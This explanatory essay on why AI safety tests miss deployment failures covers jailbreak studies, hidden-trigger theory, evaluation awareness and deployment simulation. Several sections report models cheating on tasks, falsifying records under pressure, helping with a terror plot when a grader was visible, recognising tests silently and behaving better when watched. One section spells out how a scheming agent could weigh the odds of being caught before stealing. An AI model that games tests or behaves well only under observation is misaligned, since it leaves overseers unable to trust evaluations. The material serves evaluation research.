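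A test set can omit many conditions besides length. If staff write the test messages in careful English, they leave out customers who write in Polish, misspell the product or paste in a whole email thread. Tests can also leave out faults in the shop's systems. If the refund tool always responds during tests but sometimes times out in real use, the tests can't show whether the agent tries again and refunds the customer twice.

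In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch between assumed and real conditions the "model gap", where "model" means a model of the environment. One of their examples is a software test that replaces an outside service with a stand-in and ignores the real service's limit on requests. The gap can also open after testing, as in their example of a program that passes its tests and runs correctly until a driver update leaves it with too little memory.

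D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained sets of models that differed only in their random seed. The models in each set scored almost equally on held-out data, which came from the same source as the training data but wasn't used in training. Their scores differed more under changed conditions, such as on eye photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. More held-out data of the original kind would have measured each model's score more precisely, but it wouldn't have shown which models performed well on photographs from the new camera. Similarly, two versions of the shop's agent could both pass all 3,000 tests and behave differently in long conversations.

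### Single prompts and longer conversations

Many safety benchmarks send a model one harmful request and grade one reply. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared such tests with conversations in which the attacker can adapt to the model's answers. They tested 15 proprietary models with 30,090 single prompts and with 6,986 attempts across 1,456 longer conversations. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded on 2 to 65% of the single prompts and in 8 to 88% of the attempts in conversations. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable.

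| Model | Single prompts | Attempts in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |

Some models failed more often in conversations, but all three of Amazon's Nova models failed more often on single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest failure rate of all 15 models in conversations. A tester therefore can't estimate a model's failure rate in conversations by adding a fixed amount to its single-prompt rate. The two rows for Grok 4.1 Fast come from the same model with one setting changed, so test results for one configuration may not apply to the other.

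Conley and Chang deliberately included difficult prompts and tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product might add, so the percentages don't estimate how often these models fail in real use. The two sets of tests also differ in more than length, so the experiment can't show how much of each gap is due to the conversation itself. The error margins are probably too narrow because they treat every attempt as independent, although each model had only about 97 conversations with nearly five attempts in each. That is unlikely to explain an increase as large as GPT-5.4's, which was ninefold. Every conversation involved an attacker, so the results are weak evidence about what happens in long conversations with ordinary customers.

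### Changes that are harmless one at a time

A test set can include every relevant condition and still miss a failure that occurs only when two of them are combined. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) studied such failures in four small open models that answer questions about pictures. For each of 1,500 questions, they made 20 altered versions of the picture, using five kinds of distortion, such as blur, at four strengths each. They also made 20 altered versions of the question's text, with typing errors and similar changes. Pairing every altered picture with every altered text gave 400 joint tests per question.

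They then looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in the original form and in all 40 versions with a single change. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family failed fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests on these questions. Yet one model failed at least one joint test on 29% of its questions, and the other did so on 26%. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when only the picture was slightly blurred and when only the question contained character errors, but it wrongly answered "brown" when both changes were present.

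The low percentage counts tests and the high one counts questions. To see how both can hold, suppose that each question has 40 combinations and that each combination fails independently 0.7% of the time. The share of questions with at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.993^{40} \approx 0.245.$$

About a quarter of the questions are vulnerable, although 99.3% of the tests pass.

The failures in the experiment were concentrated in some of the questions. With 400 combinations per question and the observed failure rate of 0.51%, independent failures would have given 87% of Qwen2.5-VL's questions at least one failure. Only 29% had one, and those questions failed about seven joint tests each on average. Concentration leaves fewer questions vulnerable and makes each of them easier to find, but the average failure rate doesn't show whether failures are concentrated.

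Testing only the strongest distortions can miss failures. Among questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14% for one Qwen model and 11% for the other still failed a weaker combination. This is partly because Wan and Wang generated the text changes separately at each strength, so the strongest version of a question didn't necessarily contain the errors of the weaker ones. Because a weaker combination could introduce a new typing error, the result is not clean evidence that mild distortions are as dangerous as strong ones.

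Random variation accounts for some of the failures, but probably not most of them. When Wan and Wang reran every joint failure of the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again, and about 95% or more of the affected questions still had at least one failure. When they reran an equal number of tests that had passed, three of 1,111 failed for one model and seven of 1,098 for the other. These rates are low, but they are about as high as the joint failure rates, so rerunning all the tests might have added some newly affected questions. In a manual review of 71 failures, they judged 57 to be valid, which leaves the exact share of vulnerable questions uncertain. That share may also differ for much larger models.

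### Holding conditions back on purpose

Evaluators can measure what a test set misses by holding some conditions back. Liang, Gan and colleagues did this for 31 small Python programming tasks in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026). They split each task's tests into a visible and a hidden set by the behaviour they checked, so the hidden tests did not just repeat the visible ones with new numbers. Five models wrote the programs. Between 5.6 and 18.8% of the solutions that passed all the visible tests failed the hidden ones, depending on how the models used the visible tests.

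The share was lowest, 12 of 213, when the models saw only the task description, and highest, 73 of 389, when they saw all the visible tests before writing the code. Showing the tests raised the number of solutions that passed both sets from 201 to 316, but it also made a pass on the visible tests weaker evidence that a program was sound. The models may have written code to fit the tests they saw, or the extra passes may have come from harder tasks, on which the models would otherwise have failed even the visible tests. With only 31 tasks, the exact shares could easily change.

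Liang and colleagues also let models revise code after a failed visible test, which can't help when no visible test fails. On one benchmark, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash had seen the visible tests in advance, and all 55 of its solutions passed them. It therefore received no feedback, although ten of the solutions failed the hidden tests. (The paper's text puts the number at five, but the success rate in its results table, 81.8%, implies ten.)

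*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in much larger engineering projects, such as making a database faster or designing concrete buildings. Agents had 4 to 18 hours per task and could test their work on provided cases, but the benchmark graded it on hidden ones. Scores ran from 0 for the starting solution to 100 for an estimate of the best attainable result. Across 21 tasks, the work of 14 models scored an average of 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones. In the software tasks, 134 of 896 attempts passed every provided check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

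A gap like this could arise simply because the hidden cases are harder. To check, Cole and colleagues compared the agents' work with a reference solution on the same cases:

$$(A_{\text{provided}} - A_{\text{hidden}}) - (B_{\text{provided}} - B_{\text{hidden}}),$$

where $A$ is the agents' score and $B$ the reference's. If the hidden cases are only harder, the reference should lose about as many points as the agents, and the result should be close to zero.

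The paper reports this control for one task, the concrete buildings, with six models. The agents' gap was 10.7 points larger than the gap for the best-known designs (95% interval 1.9 to 18.7). About half of the excess was related to building size, which carried more weight in the hidden set. So the agents' designs transferred worse than good designs on this task, and large buildings were a big part of the reason. The raw gap on the task, averaged over all 14 models, was only 3.1 points. The hidden buildings may therefore have been slightly easier for a good design, which would have made the agents' problem look smaller than it was.

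The other tasks did not have the same control, so it is unclear how much of the 18-point average gap comes from harder cases. The gap was larger on tasks where the hidden cases differed by design from the provided ones, averaging 23.8 points, compared with 10.6 points where both came from the same distribution.

More checking against the provided cases did not help. Cole and colleagues gave new runs of two models one more hour to improve finished work on two tasks. In half of the runs, they told the models to check each change on the provided cases and to keep the original if nothing did better. The models partly followed this instruction, resubmitting the original about seven times as often as in the other runs, but their scores on the hidden cases were no better on average. Across both groups, 92 runs made the work worse on the hidden cases, and in 80 of those the score on the provided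 cases stayed level or rose.

### Why the difficult conditions go missing

Testers tend to leave out the conditions that are hard to test. Patel (2026), who worked as an evaluator in a testing laboratory, describes this pattern in *SoK*. His example is Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as routers and firewalls. Many of the devices he discusses can either receive a connection or start one. Receiving is easy to test, because the evaluator starts the connection from their own computer and controls every detail. To test the other role, the evaluator has to make the device start a connection with particular settings, and the device may offer no way to do that. Evaluators tend to test this role less thoroughly, but the certificate records the same pass for both.

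Some security requirements concern faults that a testing laboratory can't cause from outside the product, such as a failing source of random numbers. The laboratory may then test a version that the manufacturer has modified, which differs slightly from the product customers buy. The prescribed tests also check one requirement at a time, so interactions between requirements can go untested.

Patel's account draws on public documents and one evaluator's experience between 2019 and 2021, and it gives no frequencies. The incentives he describes would apply to the shop too. A ten-message conversation takes little work to write, but a sixty-message one needs a person or program that can play a believable customer for that long. Making the refund tool time out halfway through a payment takes extra engineering. If the agent's developers also skipped long conversations and tool failures because of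 the extra work, the remaining faults will probably be more common under those conditions.

### Covering combinations systematically

Combinatorial testing makes the choice of conditions explicit by having the tester list the factors that might matter and a few values for each. The shop's list might include the customer's language, the length of the conversation, the kind of order, the payment method and the state of the refund tool. Ten factors with four values each make $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations, far too many to test.

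Pairwise testing requires only that every value of each factor appear at least once with every value of every other factor. Ten factors with four values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720. One test covers 45 of these combinations, so at least 16 tests are needed.

Twenty-eight tests are enough to cover every pair of values for any two of the ten factors. For five factors with four values each, a standard table of 16 tests covers every pair. The tester uses the table's five columns for factors 1 to 5 and again for factors 6 to 10. A factor and its copy (1 and 6, for example) then always take the same value, so the only pairs missing are those in which the two differ. To cover these, the tester adds 12 tests, one for each ordered pair of different values, with factors 1 to 5 all taking the first value and factors 6 to 10 all taking the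 second.

If "more than forty messages" is one of the four values for length, it appears in seven of the 28 tests. The shop's agent breaks the refund policy in 20% of conversations that long, so the chance of seeing at least one violation in those seven tests is $1 - 0.8^7$, or 79%.

But a pair of conditions may appear in only one test. Suppose the agent pays twice only when the conversation is long and the refund tool times out, and then only 20% of the time. A single test of that pair would have an 80% chance of missing the fault. Running the whole set 14 times would raise the chance of finding it above 95%, but would take 392 tests. The results still wouldn't show how often customers encounter the fault, because the set gives rare and common conditions similar weight. Estimating that frequency requires a sample from real use.

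Pairwise testing is also not guaranteed to catch failures that require a combination of three or more factors. The 28 tests can cover at most 44% of the three-way combinations, and covering all of them would take at least 64 tests.

Wan and Wang showed how many failures this can miss. They described each joint test by four factors: the kind and strength of the picture distortion, and the kind and strength of the text change. Sets of 25 tests that covered every pair of factor values found 53% of the affected questions for one Qwen model and 57% for the other, whereas random selection would have found about 43% for each. Starting with the strongest distortions found 65 to 68%, and an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. The failures often depended on a particular combination of all four factors, and pairwise coverage doesn't take into account which combinations are likely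 to cause failures.

The learned order is attractive for a developer who already has detailed results from earlier models. Collecting those results from scratch would have taken more than 300,000 model calls, so a developer without them might do better to start with the strongest distortions or a pairwise set.

No combinatorial method can cover a factor that nobody listed. If the shop leaves out conversation length, all 28 conversations may be short. If it lists length but only up to fifteen messages, the set will cover every listed pair and still miss the forbidden refunds. Krentsel and colleagues argue that when the environment is open and changing, no check before release can generally establish that the list of conditions is complete. They recommend extending the list with evidence from deployment.

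A tester may also think of a factor but be unable to vary it. For example, a model might behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, but every conversation in a test set is a test.

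## Failures tied to signals that tests seldom contain

A trigger can be rare in tests and common in real use. Srivastava writes $\varepsilon$ for the probability that a test input contains the trigger and $\delta$ for the probability that a real input does. The shop's tests include no long conversations, so $\varepsilon$ is zero for that trigger, but the staff could add some once somebody thought of length. It is harder to determine how much risk can stay hidden when the tester doesn't know what the trigger is.

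### Two models with the same test results

Suppose a tester knows that a model is one of two candidates, which give the same answers to every input without a particular trigger. When the trigger is present, one stays safe and the other misbehaves so plainly that a single answer would show which candidate the model is. The tester has to estimate the model's expected loss in deployment from $m$ inputs drawn at random from the test distribution.

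To work out how often the tester will be unable to decide between the two candidates, Srivastava uses a coupling, which here means running both on the same random draws. The two records for an input are identical unless the input contains the trigger, so they match with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. All $m$ pairs match with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, and when they do, the tester can't tell which candidate produced the records.

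The candidates' expected losses in deployment differ by at least $\delta L$, where $L$ is the difference in expected loss between inputs with and without the trigger. Whatever estimate the tester reports, it is at least $\delta L/2$ away from the truth for one of the two. If both candidates are equally likely, a tester whose records match will be on the wrong side half the time. The expected error, for whichever candidate the tester handles worse, is therefore at least

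$$\frac{\delta L}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\cdot(1-\varepsilon)^m = \frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in 100,000 and in a fifth of real inputs. The unsafe candidate causes a loss of 1 only when the trigger appears, so its true expected loss is 0.2, while the safe candidate's is 0. A tester who runs 10,000 inputs has a 90% chance of never seeing the trigger, and the bound on the expected error is 0.045. This bound is somewhat loose, since the tester's best choice after a run with no losses is to report about 0.095, which gives an expected error of about 0.095 for either candidate.

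The tester would need about 300,000 test inputs for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger, whereas 14 inputs from real use would give the same chance. The error is large because the test inputs are drawn from the wrong distribution, and the proof assumes that the tester has no access to the right one.

### When the tester chooses the inputs

A red team doesn't draw its inputs at random. For testers who choose each input in the light of earlier answers, Srivastava constructs a trigger with no pattern to find. A randomly chosen hash function gives every possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the unsafe model misbehaves whenever the number is below $\varepsilon$. Earlier answers give no hint about the next input's number, so each new query has a probability of $\varepsilon$ of hitting the trigger, however cleverly the tester picks it. The chance of a hit in $m$ queries is at most $m\varepsilon$,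 and the worst-case expected error is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

With the numbers from before, this is about 0.000002, or 20,000 times smaller than the bound for random draws. The formula no longer contains $\delta$, because the hash makes the trigger as rare among real inputs as among test inputs. On average, one real input in 100,000 would set off the failure, so a tester who declared the model safe without running any tests would be wrong by no more than 0.00001 on average. The result shows that clever questioning can't reliably find a failure that is both very rare and without any pattern. Because the failure is so rare, the result does not establish a large hidden risk in deployment, as Srivastava acknowledges in remarks on the theorem.

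A large risk can stay hidden from a tester who picks the questions only if real inputs contain something the tester can't produce. Srivastava constructs such inputs with a trapdoor one-way function $f$, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key, the trapdoor. Each input has two parts, $x$ and a code $\pi$, and the model misbehaves only if $f(\pi) = x$. The deployment environment has the key and attaches a matching code to every $x$, so $\delta = 1$. A tester without the key can only guess the code, and a random guess succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$ if $x$ is $n$ bits long. No tester with realistic computing power could distinguish the unsafe model from a safe one, except with negligible probability.

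For the failure to stay hidden, the tester must also be unable to compute $f$ in the easy direction. Otherwise, the tester could pick a code, compute the matching $x$ and submit the pair. The tester must also have no inputs from deployment, since a single copied input would carry a valid code and trigger the failure. Against a tester with these limits, a long secret password would hide the failure about as well as the trapdoor.

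These results come from a single-author preprint about worst cases. Srivastava says the bounds do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. The paper is also unpolished, with a failed calculation and its correction both left in the proof of the white-box result. The theorem on random draws is still useful because it requires only a feature that tests seldom contain and real use often does. It does not depend on cryptography or on anyone sabotaging the model.

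### Triggers that nobody planted

Ordinary training can create such a feature. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them broken in ways that encouraged cheating. The model, nicknamed "Hacker Opus", cheated on graded tasks but still refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot. However, the model would help with the plot if the researchers told it that they would grade its work and left a grader visible. Nobody had designed visible grading as a trigger, and a safety test without a visible grader would have missed the failure.

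The more common worry is the reverse, that a model with evaluation awareness behaves well when it sees signs of a test and worse when it doesn't. In Srivastava's terms, the trigger is whatever makes a situation look real, $\varepsilon$ is the share of test inputs that look real to the model, and $\delta$ is the share of real inputs that do. This trigger could hide a failure only if the model can tell test inputs from real ones and acts on the difference. Researchers have measured whether models can tell the difference much more often than whether they act on it.

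### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked them which came from tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports the scores on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. Two human reviewers scored 0.81 on chat transcripts and 0.996 on agent transcripts. All the models guessed "test" too often, and some took the researchers' question as a sign of a test, which is a problem for any study that measures test recognition by asking the model.

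In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) repeated the chat part with 37 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The best scored 0.714, and 24 did better than chance. Training a model to follow instructions improved its score more than making it larger did.

They then used prompts in which format and purpose varied separately, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked casual. The best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing. Much of the models' apparent recognition of tests was recognition of a format. This is reassuring about how much these small models understand, but less reassuring about hidden failures, because if tests nearly always have a format that real requests lack, that format can trigger different behavior whether or not the model has any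 notion of being tested.

Larger models seem to be better at recognizing tests, and still improving. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found evaluation awareness in several leading Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the laboratory's measure. This score can't be compared with those above, which come from a different task.

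On 3 December 2026, OpenAI published a statement on its tests, *How we measure alignment*. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the company finds that each generation of its models detects tests better than the last. The clues are inconsistent answers from simulated tools, made-up data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A test environment that looked realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. OpenAI warns that it could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use.

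A month earlier, two of the company's researchers, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), had compared six models' behaviour in a test and in real use in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. The test measures whether an agent respects the warnings it meets during its work. The researchers matched it with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The models' reasoning traces mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, compared with 4.6 to 23.5% in real use.

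These numbers allow a rough check on how far Srivastava's worst case applies. If models take a situation to be real whenever their reasoning traces don't mention a test, then they took 16 to 43% of the test runs to be real, which is far more than one in 100,000. In twenty such tests, a model that ignored every warning it took to be real would almost certainly ignore at least one.

### Recognition that leaves no trace

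The estimate is far too optimistic if models recognise tests without saying so in their reasoning, and there is some evidence that they do. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview of the subject, reports that Anthropic's model Mythos recognised tests and changed its behaviour with no sign of this in its reasoning trace, and that researchers found out only by examining the model's internals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined distinguished internally between tests and real use in at least some layers, although this alone doesn't show that the models use the distinction.

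Training may also teach a model to stop mentioning tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) followed OpenAI's o3 through part of its training on difficult tasks, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of runs whose reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that part of training included none. The paper also tracked a broader category, "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task as described.

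In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, an agent has to record measurements that exceed a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify them. Near the end of the early stage of training, metagaming appeared in 54.9% of runs and bad behaviour in 95.2%. In the finished model, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model learned to record the true values for good reasons or learned to behave well in tests without saying why.

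Silent recognition would lower the measured rates for every model, so the published figures are best read as minimums. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. Some outside evaluators have already limited their conclusions. METR, which assesses leading models, rated its agreement as "Uncertain" for the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals, according to the overview that discusses Mythos. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites another evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment at all because the model mentioned being tested so often.

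### Whether models act on what they notice

To measure how recognition affects behaviour, an experimenter has to change what the model believes about the situation and keep the task the same. Nayan and colleagues tried this by adding a sentence to 200 harmful requests and giving them to 35 models. Without the sentence, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests on average. They complied with 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and with 12.2% when told that the situation was real.

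Both sentences made the models more careful, by about the same amount. The models were no safer when told about a grader than when told that the situation was real, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that test scores are an optimistic upper bound on safety. A sentence calling the situation hypothetical had a large effect on a few models, raising compliance by 30 points for Qwen2 7B. But a hypothetical request resembles a test only loosely, and here the more test-like wording made the model less safe. Only one of the 15 correlations between the paper's measures was significant. Models that were better at detecting tests were less resistant to changes of framing (a correlation of −0.79).

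Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, which is again the direction that few people expected. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect, raising the success rate when the stated purpose was right and lowering it when the purpose was wrong.

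The models' guesses about the test's purpose fit this result. Infobae reports an overall success rate of 46.1%. The rate was 61.3% when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an agent reads. A warning in a file can look like a planted instruction, so a model that thinks it passes by ignoring planted instructions will ignore the warning.

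The intervention is better evidence than the guesses, because harder runs could both mislead a model about the purpose and make it fail. The gap between test and real use is even weaker evidence, because Hsu and Arnesen matched the situations only approximately and the test may have been harder. But the experiment shows that a test can exaggerate a failure as well as hide one, and that knowing how often a model recognises tests is not enough to correct the score.

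A small experiment on a newer model suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a test that tempts the model to misbehave, in this case by cheating on a task. When peralice added a line to tell the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 53% of runs with the line and 57% without it.

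Peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment. The line also stated what the benchmark measured, so the drop may have come from knowing the test's purpose and not merely from knowing about the test. That would agree with Hsu and Arnesen's result. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed task from an ordinary programming benchmark, which had not been built as a honeypot. An evaluator who relied only on honeypots might therefore have mistaken a model that was good at spotting honeypots for an honest one.

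Experimenters can also change a model's apparent beliefs by altering its internal features. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic weakened features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more often, which suggests that some of its good behaviour in tests depended on recognising them. But weakening a feature linked to suspicion could also make a model worse at noticing harmful requests, so the extra misbehaviour may not reflect how the model behaves in real use.

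### Safe tests and dangerous deployments

Better tests might remove the signs that current models notice, but some signs arguably can't be removed. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its agent would empty the company's bank account if it had the chance. The shop can't give an untested agent control of the real account, so it connects the agent to a simulated one. Once the agent is in use, it needs the real account to do its job and could do real harm. A safe test must therefore differ from deployment in some way.

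A capable agent could look for signs that it is in a simulation. Transfers might clear instantly, every customer might have joined last month, or a supplier's invoice might refer to a delivery that appears nowhere else. The tester has to keep all such details consistent, because the agent needs to find only one mistake. The more information the agent can reach, the more work it takes to build a convincing simulation. An agent trying to misbehave without being caught could wait for a situation so detailed that no tester would have done the work of faking it. It wouldn't have to recognise every test, because it could behave well whenever it was in doubt.

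Testers can't easily measure whether a new model can tell tests from deployment, because they have no record of its behaviour in deployment before they deploy it. They could build a mock test and a mock deployment and check whether the model treats them differently, but the mock deployment also has to be safe, so the model might recognise it as a test too. A model that recognised both as tests would treat them alike and appear unable to tell tests from deployment.

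The argument applies only to some failures. For example, a test can exactly reproduce a real conversation in which an agent states the wrong return period, because a wrong answer harms nobody in a test. The argument also concerns a model that has a harmful aim, plans ahead and hides its intentions. Nothing in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment requires such a model, and their models seemed instead to have misunderstood what they were asked to do.

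One response is to make tests realistic enough that current models, which have a limited ability to spot tests, can't recognize them. Business Standard describes how Anthropic builds scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* goes further and continues real conversations from an earlier model's use. If people with the same information couldn't tell staged situations from real ones, that would be some evidence that a model of roughly human ability couldn't either. The agent transcripts of 2025 fell far short of that standard, because Needham's human reviewers sorted them into staged and real almost perfectly. Anthropic doesn't consider realism sufficient and plans to keep using other lines of evidence as well.

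### Making the model's guess a risky bet

Another reply accepts that the model will see some signs and tries to make acting on them a bad bet. Let $N_{\text{real}}$ be the number of real chances to do serious harm that a model will meet, and $N_{\text{test}}$ the number that testers stage. If some sign appears in a share $\delta$ of the real chances and a share $\varepsilon$ of the staged ones, then the odds that a chance with the sign is real are

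$$\frac{N_{\text{real}}\,\delta}{N_{\text{test}}\,\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the shop's agent will have ten real chances to steal a large sum, and the shop stages 1,000 more as tests. Without any sign to tell them apart, the odds are 100 to 1 that a chance is a test. Now suppose the agent notices a sign that appears in half of the real chances but in only one in 10,000 staged ones. When the sign is present, the odds are 50 to 1 that the chance is real. If the agent would lose ten times as much by being caught as it would gain by stealing, it needs odds better than 10 to 1, so stealing is worth the risk when the sign is present.

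The shop can change this by including the sign in one staged chance in twenty. The odds that a chance with the sign is a test then become 10:1, and the agent does better to behave. Running ten times as many tests would also help, but it would only lower the odds that such a chance is real from 50:1 to 5:1. Rarer signs would require still more tests, whereas raising $\varepsilon$ addresses the sign directly.

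Developers could instead lower $\delta$ by making real use look more like a test, for example by adding similar glitches. But they can copy only the flaws they know about, and they can't falsify order amounts or account balances without spoiling the agent's work. Restricting what the agent can look up, both in tests and in real use, removes many signs at once. This might be acceptable for a refund agent, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent that manages the whole company's finances.

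It is uncertain whether any current model weighs its chances in this way, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that reasoning about tests can depend on incentives. They told o3 that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. Early in training, o3 began to reason significantly more about the evaluation. This increase did not occur when they told it instead that a score below the threshold would block deployment.

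A model deterred only by the risk of being caught would still misbehave wherever it believed nobody was watching. The deterrent also works only for signs that testers know about and can safely stage. The shop could open a real bank account with 500 in it and let the agent manage it, which would make a small theft possible and harmless enough to test. It could not do the same with its payroll account, so $\varepsilon$ would stay at zero for an opportunity to steal that much.

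## Drawing test inputs from real use

The shop could take its test inputs from real conversations instead of guessing which conditions matter. These would include the long threads, misspellings and odd orders that its staff didn't think of, and an agent answering a real complaint would see few signs of a test. A new model has no real conversations yet, so OpenAI uses those of the model before it. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes this method, called Deployment Simulation, and checks its forecasts against what happened once the models were in use.

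### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose OpenAI wants to release model X while people are using model Y. The method takes five steps:

1. Draw recent conversations with Y at random, pick a user message in each, and delete everything after it. What remains is called the prefix.
2. Have X write the next reply to each prefix.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
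4. Write grading instructions for each kind on the list, freeze them, and have another model grade the replies. The share it flags is the forecast for X.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare.

Let $D_Y$ be the distribution of prefixes that arise when people use Y, and $p_X(h)$ the probability that X misbehaves in its next reply to prefix $h$. The forecast and the true rate are then

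$$\text{forecast} = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_Y}[\,p_X(h)\,], \qquad \text{true rate} = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_X}[\,p_X(h)\,].$$

The two agree if people use X much as they used Y and if the replay reproduces the conditions of real use. Each prefix gets one reply, so a larger simulation always requires new prompts rather than repeats.

This would help the shop test long conversations if it had logs from an earlier agent. If 3% of the prefixes ran past forty messages, 3,000 replays would include about 90 of them. If the new agent granted a forbidden refund in one in ten of those replies, the test would produce about nine such refunds, even if nobody had thought of length as a factor.

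The OpenAI team tried the method on the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying information. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

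The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April. The model was in use by then, but the team did not look at the outcomes until the next day. The final forecasts were therefore blinded, but too late to inform the release.

### Checking the forecasts

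For comparison, the team used OpenAI's existing test of hard prompts, which are real conversations chosen because earlier models misbehaved in them. This test covers nine of the 20 categories. Over the three changes of model, the real rates in these nine categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the hard prompts in seven.

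Some details make the gap a little less impressive. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were in the extremism category, where every model had a perfect score and the test therefore predicted no change. Without that category, the simulation got nine out of ten right and the hard prompts got seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the hard prompts did slightly better, with nine right to the simulation's eight. Only four of the 13 large changes come from the blinded study of GPT-5.4, although the simulation got all four right.

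Hard prompts can also give a wrong idea of how common a failure is. GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt about non-violent crime. To turn such scores into rates, the team fitted a line for each category through the results of the three earlier models. The estimate for this category was 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The simulation's estimate was 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

The team had planned a formal test of whether the simulation predicted rates better than the hard prompts did. The test scores each prediction by the probability it gave to the real counts, then takes the difference between the two methods' scores in each of the nine categories. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to have either sign. Of the 512 possible patterns of signs, 24 favour the simulation at least as much as the observed pattern does, so $p = 24/512 = 0.047$.

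*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* warns against treating this as confirmation, because the team corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The correction made the rival method stronger, which is evidence of the team's honesty. The value of $p$ was 0.006 with the blinded forecasts as registered, but 0.13 with the forecasts from before the release, which were the only ones a release decision could have used.

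### The old model's rates are a hard forecast to beat

A developer already knows how often the current model misbehaves, so the simplest forecast for the next model is the same rate, $\mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_Y}[p_Y(h)]$ in the notation above. The simulation requires generating hundreds of thousands of replies, so it should be more accurate than this forecast.

Overall it did not. It was closer than GPT-5.2's old rates in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse ($p = 0.66$). The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

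| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

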